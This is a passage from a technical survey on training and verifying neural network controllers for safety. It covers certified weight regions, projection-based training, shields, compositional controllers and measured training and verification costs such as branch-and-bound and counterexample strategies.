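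Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two grid worlds, including Frozen Lake, where the agent has to cross ice without falling into holes. The adapted networks stayed safe on the original task and did comparatively well on the new one. They also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, and found that it could lose the safe behaviour. They attribute this to the penalty being soft, which means a strong enough reward can outweigh it.

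A certified region does not make the network larger or slower to run, but it restricts training to the weight values inside the region. With the bounds that SafeAdapt uses, the region also tends to shrink as networks get deeper, because the bounds loosen with every layer. For an aircraft property, the bounds would be looser still, because they would have to hold over a whole set of inputs as well as a whole box of weights. Neither paper compares its method with a train-and-verify loop.

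### Projection onto controllers already proved safe

A certified region starts from a trained network. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, instead work out which controllers are safe before training any. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the possible states into boxes, and divide the possible linear controllers into families with similar coefficients.
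2. For each box and family, enclose all the states that the system could reach in one step.
3. Mark a box as unsafe if every family could lead from it to an obstacle or to another unsafe box. Repeat until there are no new unsafe boxes.
4. For each remaining box, choose a safe family and train a small ReLU network for use in that box.
5. Adjust the network's last layer so that each of its linear formulas in the box belongs to the chosen family. This adjustment is the projection, and a linear program finds it.

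Suppose a robot at position x moves to x + u and must stay above 0. In the box from 1 to 2, the family of allowed controllers is u = Kx + b, with K between −0.5 and 0 and b between −0.4 and 0. The lowest possible next position is 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.1, so every controller in the family keeps the robot above 0 in this step. If every possible next position also lies in a safe box, the whole family is safe. If training produced K = −0.6, the projection would move the network back into the family.

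The same family contains the controller with K = 0 and b = 0, which never moves the robot. This controller is safe but never reaches a goal somewhere else, so the projection can enforce safety but not arrival. To prove arrival, the designer has to show that the trained network moves every state in a box closer to the goal. The calculation before training shows only that some states can get closer with some controller in the family. Sun and Shoukry choose the family that can move the largest part of the box closer to the goal, and bias training towards it. They still have to check arrival separately, and if a box fails, they retrain only that box's network.

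Training the controller to reach its goal therefore can't undo the safety proof, and retraining in one box doesn't alter the controller in another. In a simulation of a wheeled robot with three state variables, Sun and Shoukry used 552 boxes and networks with only four hidden neurons each. The calculation before training took a little over two minutes, collecting examples from an expert controller took six, and training with projection took nearly eight. They also trained ordinary networks with up to three layers of 128 neurons on the same examples, and each collided with obstacles from some starting states. The comparison didn't include retraining these networks on the collisions, which a train-and-verify loop would have done.

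The number of boxes limits the method. In a series of simple linear systems, it grew from 69 with two state variables to 17,664 with ten, and the time to compute the moves between boxes grew from under a second to 2.7 hours. Sun and Shoukry found that the projection usually changed the weights little, but they didn't measure how much it reduces performance. The finished controller uses step functions to select the network for the current box, so it isn't a single ordinary ReLU network, and its output can jump at the borders between boxes.

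### Shields and verified fallback controllers

A shield lets the network output unsafe actions but stops them from reaching the system. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) build a shield from linear controllers. They generate ten controllers with a standard design method, then search for a sequence of them that keeps all reachable states safe, with a possible switch every 100 steps. Enclosures of the reachable states are much easier to calculate for these controllers than for a neural network, because a linear system with a linear controller stays linear.

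At each step, the neural network proposes an action and the shield predicts where it could lead. The shield allows the action if every possible next state is either in the starting set or close enough to where the fallback controller would have gone. Otherwise it applies the fallback's action. For example, if the starting set is −0.5 to 0.5 and the fallback would take the system to 0.1, with a verified allowance of 0.2 either way, the next state must be in the starting set or between −0.1 and 0.3. The shield would therefore override an action that could lead anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, even if the safe limit is 1. It allows only actions its proof covers, so it will sometimes block harmless ones.

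Xiong and Jagannathan prove that the system stays safe for a fixed number of steps, 500 or 1,000 in their tests. The proof assumes linear dynamics, which may change over time, and noise within known limits. It doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the designer can retrain the network for any purpose without repeating the verification. But if there are several safety limits, the fallback has to satisfy them all at once. Their tests combine upper and lower limits on many state variables.

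The shield was active both during and after training. Shielded networks never violated the limits during training, while unshielded ones did so between 3 and about 3.6 million times, depending on the task. The shielded controller also earned a higher reward than an unshielded network in 19 of the 23 tasks listed. It earned less in the other four, two with carts balancing poles and two with platoons of cars, where it lost 24% to 40%. It did better than the linear controllers alone in every task.

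Verification took seconds for most tasks and about 49 minutes on average for the largest, which has 896 state variables. The largest systems consist of many shifted copies of one smaller model, so they may be easier than a single system with that many variables. Xiong and Jagannathan also compared their search with an earlier tool that builds linear fallbacks using certificates and a counterexample-guided loop. The earlier tool found no verified controller within an hour in 13 of 20 tasks. The comparison favours the new search on linear systems, but it did not involve retraining neural networks.

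Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield can hide a network's loss of safe behaviour. The system then stays safe only while the shield is running. This may be acceptable to a designer who needs a safe system rather than a safe network, but the shield's model and measurements have to be right at every step.

### Dividing the task among several networks

Using separate networks for separate parts of a task also prevents interference, because the networks share no weights. Wu and colleagues chose a controller based on the starting state. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) switched between networks during a run. To drive a small simulated racing car around a track without hitting the walls, they trained one network for each of five kinds of track segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right.

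Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, which contain the states in which the car may enter and leave. The proof has two parts:

- From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region safely within a limited number of steps.
- Every state in an exit region leads to an allowed entry state for whichever segment comes next.

Because the order of the segments isn't known beforehand, the second part has to hold for all 25 pairs of segment types. If both parts hold, the car can safely complete any sequence of these segments, however long. Enclosure errors don't build up along the track, because the analysis of each segment starts afresh from its entry region.

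If a designer retrains one network and the car still gets from the same entry region to the same exit region, the handovers remain valid. If the exit region grows, every handover from that segment needs another check. Finding suitable regions by hand is difficult, so Ivanov and colleagues propose them from simulated runs and check them with a verifier.

The car can't directly observe which segment it is in, so another network chooses the controller using a laser sensor's measurements of the distances to the walls. Before the corner comes into view, a sharp right turn can look like a straight segment, and the car may use the wrong controller for a while. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verify the complete system, including such mistakes. Although the networks share no weights, the proof for a sharp turn can therefore depend on the network for straight segments, and retraining that network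 could invalidate the proof.

Ivanov and colleagues also report that a single network for an example track was much harder to train than the separate ones. This supports dividing the task, but it doesn't show how dividing it compares with repeatedly retraining a single network on counterexamples until it passes.

ACAS Xu and HorizontalCAS also divide their task among several networks, but they select the network using inputs they already have, so they need no extra network to make that choice. Handovers between networks still matter, as shown by the unsafe ACAS Xu encounter that passed through four networks.

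## Measured costs of training and verification

Methods that avoid full retraining either restrict what the network can learn or add parts to it. Whether they are worth using depends partly on how long the ordinary loop of training and verification takes, and on which of the two steps takes up most of that time.

### A cost model

Suppose a loop takes R rounds to satisfy K properties. Let Tᵣ be the training time in round r, and Vᵣₖ the time to check property k on that round's network. If the checks run one after another, the total time is the sum over all rounds of

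Tᵣ + Vᵣ₁ + Vᵣ₂ + … + VᵣK.

If the checks run in parallel, each round waits only for the slowest one, and the total is the sum over all rounds of

Tᵣ + max(Vᵣ₁, …, VᵣK).

Running checks in parallel helps most when they take similar times. With 60 seconds of training and six checks of 20 seconds each, it cuts a round from 180 seconds to 80. If five checks take 2 seconds each and the sixth takes 120, running them in parallel only cuts the round from 190 seconds to 180.

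A new property adds one check to every round. It may also add rounds, and each extra round repeats the training and all the other checks. The final round is often the slowest to verify, because a failed check can stop at the first counterexample, while a proof has to cover the whole input set.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a safety property is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it is real. A method that always found counterexamples quickly could also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling and logic problems. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

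A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. This is a standard NP-complete problem. A network can encode it with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The clause above becomes

max(0, r − p − q),

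which is 1 if p and q are false and r is true, and 0 for every other choice of true and false. To penalise values between 0 and 1, the network also adds the term

p − max(0, 2p − 1)

for each variable. This term is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. The output is the sum of all the terms, so it is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. The property "the output is always positive" therefore has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. One hidden layer is enough for this, so even shallow networks can be hard to verify.

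The result describes the worst case, and a trained controller may be much easier to verify. It also applies to a single property. Checking ten properties of similar difficulty takes about ten times as long as checking one, but each extra ReLU can double the number of cases in each check.

### Branch-and-bound in practice

Modern verifiers avoid most of these cases by working with bounds. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes the usual order in α,β-CROWN:

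1. A falsifier searches for a counterexample from many starting points. If it finds one, the check ends.
2. The verifier computes one set of bounds for the whole input box. If these prove the property, the check ends.
3. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box, computes bounds for each part and keeps splitting the parts it can't yet prove. It also looks for counterexamples in them. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown".

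To compute the bounds, the verifier first finds limits l and u on the input z of each ReLU. If both have the same sign, the ReLU is stable, meaning that it is always on or always off in this box and adds no error. If l is negative and u is positive, the upper of the two straight lines that enclose the ReLU is

u(z − l)/(u − l).

At z = 0, where the ReLU outputs zero, this line is 0.5 too high if z runs from −1 to 1, but only 0.25 too high if z runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Splitting a box therefore reduces the error and makes more ReLUs stable.

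The number of unstable ReLUs matters more than the total number. If 20 of a network's 300 ReLUs are unstable in a given box, there are at most 2²⁰ cases to check there, or about a million. With 40 unstable ReLUs, the limit is about a trillion.

Computing one set of bounds takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. When the verifier splits a box, a common rule is to split the side across which the lower bound varies most. For example, the lower bound might be 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ plus a constant, on a box with width 1 in x₁ and 10 in x₂. This bound varies by 3 across the first side and by 1 across the second, so the rule splits the first side although it is shorter.

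When a query has several properties, the verifier puts the boxes for all of them on one list, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. Sharing a list lets the processor work on several properties at once, so a small extra check may add less time than the sequential model predicts.

The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In a master's thesis from Delft, *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2023) halves every side of a box at each split. The boxes start at size 0.2, and the verifier stops splitting them once they are no larger than 0.005, which takes six halvings. One starting box can then become 4,096 boxes for a pendulum with two state variables, and about 16.8 million for a navigation task with four. Splitting one side at a time can avoid many of these boxes if only a few inputs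 affect the property.

### Timings from the robot-manners experiments

Zavatteri and colleagues timed each part of their loop on a network that rates how appropriate eight household tasks would be for a robot, given who is in the room. The network has 28 inputs, including the distances to the nearest child and the nearest animal. They certified two properties, each in separate runs:

- If a child is within 0.6 metres, no task may score lower than mopping the floor.
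- Mopping with a person within 0.6 metres may never score higher than mopping in any situation with an animal within 0.6 metres.

The second property compares two situations, so its query contains two copies of the network. For each property, the experiments covered five network shapes, with 54 to 100 ReLUs, and three learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. All 30 runs ended with a proof. The table shows some of the fastest and slowest runs.

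| Property | Hidden layers × ReLUs per layer | Learning rate | Rounds | Training (s) | Verification (s) | Test loss, first and final network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 10 × 10 | 0.01 | 21 | 805 | 22 | 0.066, 0.066 |
| Child | 6 × 9 | 0.001 | 65 | 5,683 | 33 | 0.059, 0.067 |
| Child | 10 × 10 | 0.001 | 41 | 3,015 | 5,772 | 0.060, 0.061 |
| Person and animal | 7 × 8 | 0.01 | 2 | 41 | 0.1 | 0.061, 0.066 |
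| Person and animal | 10 × 10 | 0.0001 | 62 | 9,035 | 247 | 0.062, 0.105 |
| Person and animal | 7 × 8 | 0.001 | 97 | 23,599 | 109 | 0.060, 0.113 |
| Person and animal | 6 × 9 | 0.0001 | 136 | 51,005 | 91 | 0.060, 0.161 |

The 30 runs took 34 hours in total, 94% of it for training and 5% for verification. One run accounted for almost nine-tenths of the verification time. In each of the other 29, verification took no more than 5% of the total.

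The third row is the exception. Verification took 5,772 of its 8,863 seconds, an average of 141 seconds per check. The other two runs with the same property and network shape averaged 1 and 2 seconds per check. All three networks have the same number of ReLUs, so the difference must come from the weights. A few very slow checks may account for most of the average. If retraining can make the next check a hundred times slower, it is hard to predict how long the loop will take.

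The longest run took over 14 hours, of which verification took a minute and a half. It needed many rounds, and the rounds also became slower because each one added training data. The loop started with 8,840 training pairs and added 118,480 more, about 871 per round. If n₀ is the original number of pairs and m the number added per round, R passes through the growing data set process about

n₀R + mR²/2

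pairs. For 136 rounds, the first term is 1.2 million and the second is 8.1 million. Doubling the number of rounds can therefore nearly quadruple the training time. A loop could limit this growth by discarding some of the older samples, at the risk of losing what they protect.

The slow runs also produced the least accurate networks. For the child property, the test loss hardly changed and never exceeded 0.067. For the other property, it rose above 0.1 in the three longest runs, and in the longest it went from 0.060 to 0.161. The loss is a mean squared error on scores scaled from 0 to 1, so the typical error in the longest run grew from about 1 point to 1.6 on the original scale of 1 to 5.

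Much of the training time comes from starting every round with random weights. Each round makes up to 100 passes through the data, stopping early if the network stops improving. Muraro's loop makes one pass per round, starting from the existing weights. If Muraro had repeated the original 1,000 passes in every round, an average joint run of 14 rounds would have needed about 14,000 passes instead of 14. But a fresh start can escape weights that are hard to repair or verify. A fair comparison would run both versions on the same networks and properties.

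Zavatteri and colleagues never tried to certify both properties in one network, although the properties are compatible, since a network that gave every task the same score in every situation would satisfy both. In most of their runs, checking a second property in each round would have added only seconds, so the extra time for a joint run would depend mainly on how many more rounds of training it needed.

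### First counterexample or worst counterexample

An early-exit verifier makes each failed check faster but may return a less useful counterexample. To measure this trade-off, Boetius and colleagues modified one verifier so that it could either stop at the first violation or continue until it found the worst one. In both modes it returned a single counterexample, and the repair method was SpecRepair's penalty training. They used two main test sets, with three hours for each repair:

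- 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated property 2
- a digit classifier with 50 groups of 25 images, where each image has its own property requiring the correct label under small changes

Early exit usually led to a faster repair on both sets, even though searching for the worst violation more often needed fewer rounds. To confirm that a violation is the worst, a verifier must rule out a worse one everywhere else, which takes about as much work as a proof. With early exit, a loop for one property does that work only in the last round.

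| | Worst violation | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu repairs completed | 28 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Digit groups repaired | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Median agreement with the original ACAS Xu network | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Median accuracy on digits | 97.4% | 97.5% |

The failed worst-violation runs on these two sets timed out. On a much smaller network with 20 hidden neurons, the two modes rarely differed by more than 30 seconds.

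A falsifier can be even faster, but the best choice of falsifier depends on the task. For the digit classifier, Boetius and colleagues used the basic iterative method (BIM), which follows the gradient towards a violation from ten random starting points. Each search took about a tenth of the verifier's time and sometimes found larger violations. Repair that began with BIM was the fastest method in 70% of cases, compared with 26% for the early-exit verifier alone.

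On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples. SpecAttack, the falsifier that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues developed, found them, again in about a tenth of the verifier's time. But the repair as a whole sped up by less than that, because SpecAttack sometimes led to extra rounds or to networks that took longer to verify at the end. It also gave no advantage on the digits, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs and each image has 784 of them.

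Boetius and colleagues often had to run the verifier more than once, unlike Bauer-Marquart and colleagues. The verifier often found violations after the falsifier could find no more, and repair then had to continue for several more rounds. A budget for only one proof per property may therefore be too small.

Training time also depends on how many counterexamples each check returns. Wang trained a barrier function for a pendulum, using a network with 36 hidden neurons, and compared a branch-and-bound verifier with a logic solver. The two took similar times per check, 16 and 15 seconds. Dividing these by the reported time per counterexample suggests that branch-and-bound returned about 4,000 new training points per check and the logic solver about 11. Training with branch-and-bound ended with a proof after 20 minutes, while training with the logic solver reached its limit on rounds after 89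 minutes without a proof. The branch-and-bound points are the centres of boxes where the verifier could not prove the barrier conditions, so some may not be real violations. Those points can still help training by showing where the bounds are too loose.

### How several properties change the balance

The ACAS Xu comparison used one property per network. Early exit has less of an advantage with several properties, because the verifier finds no counterexample for a property that currently holds and must complete the full proof with or without early exit.

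Suppose training takes 60 seconds, finding a counterexample with early exit takes 5 seconds, and proving a property or searching for its worst violation takes 100 seconds. Suppose also that the controller needs ten repairs with early exit and six with the worst violation, regardless of the number of properties, that exactly one property fails before each repair, and that the checks run one after another.

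| Method | Total for 1 property (s) | Total for 6 properties (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | 750 | 6,250 |
| Worst violation | 1,060 | 4,560 |
| Falsifier in each round, proofs only at the end | 710 | 1,260 |

With six properties, early exit takes 500 seconds per round to prove the five that hold, and retraining then invalidates those proofs. Searching for the worst violation becomes faster overall because it needs fewer rounds. The last row assumes ten repairs and a falsifier that takes 1 second per property and misses no violations until the final round. The falsifier avoids proofs that the next round of retraining would invalidate, so it saves the most time when there are many properties.

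Slower training also favours searching for the worst violation. With one property and 300 seconds of training, early exit would take 3,150 seconds and the worst-violation search would take 2,500. A loop that restarts from random weights, as in the robot-manners experiments, might therefore benefit from better counterexamples even if they take longer to find.

The number of properties also determines whether verification takes longer than training. In one typical robot-manners run, a round took about 42 seconds to train and 0.37 seconds to verify, so verification would take as long as training only with more than 100 similar properties. If continuing from the old weights cut training to 2 seconds, six properties would be enough.

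The same model applies to Muraro's aircraft networks. The joint runs took 300 fewer rounds of training than the separate runs (557 versus 857), but required 2,485 more checks because each joint round included six. If the checks run one after another, the joint runs save time only when a round of training takes over eight times as long as an average check. Running the checks in parallel would make the joint runs faster than the separate runs in most cases.

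These experiments don't show how total time grows as properties are added. Zavatteri and colleagues certified each property alone, and Boetius and colleagues kept their groups at 25 images. A direct test would time the same network with one, two, four and eight properties, repeat each run several times, and record training and verification times separately.

### Reusing work between rounds

Retraining changes the weights, so a verifier can't reuse its old bounds, but it could start the next check from the smaller boxes into which it had divided the input set. If each split produces two boxes, a proof that ends with N boxes has computed bounds for 2N − 1 boxes, including the larger ones it had to split. Starting from the final boxes saves almost half of this work, provided they are still small enough. If each split produces four boxes, as in Wang's pendulum, it saves only about a quarter.

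Wang's loop restarts from the coarse boxes in every round, whereas certified training can keep the boxes it has split. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives no separate timing for this reuse. Larger savings would require a proof that stays valid after the weights change, such as one covering a whole region of weights.

### Current limits on size

The size of network that current verifiers can handle depends on the property being checked. The digit classifier in Boetius and colleagues' experiments has 784 inputs and 880 ReLUs, far more than an ACAS Xu network, yet the repair loop proved 25 properties together in all 50 early-exit repairs. Each property covered changes of at most 0.03 per pixel, and such small input sets tend to leave most ReLUs stable. A controller property may cover a much larger part of the input range, so a smaller network can be harder to verify.

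VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares neural network verifiers under common conditions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers ran the tools on cloud machines of equal cost, and each team had to choose its settings before the final test sets became public. The competition doesn't measure a whole loop of training and verification, where each round produces a new network to verify and training can make that network easier or harder to check.

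The two-stage method from 2025 fully proved stability only for systems with up to four state variables, and its partial proof for the six-variable planar quadrotor took about 58 hours. A loop that ran a check of that length in each of ten rounds would spend about 24 days on verification alone. For systems of that size, a designer has to remove most violations with a falsifier and save the full proof for the end. Certified training can also shorten the proof, but it adds bound computations to every training step.
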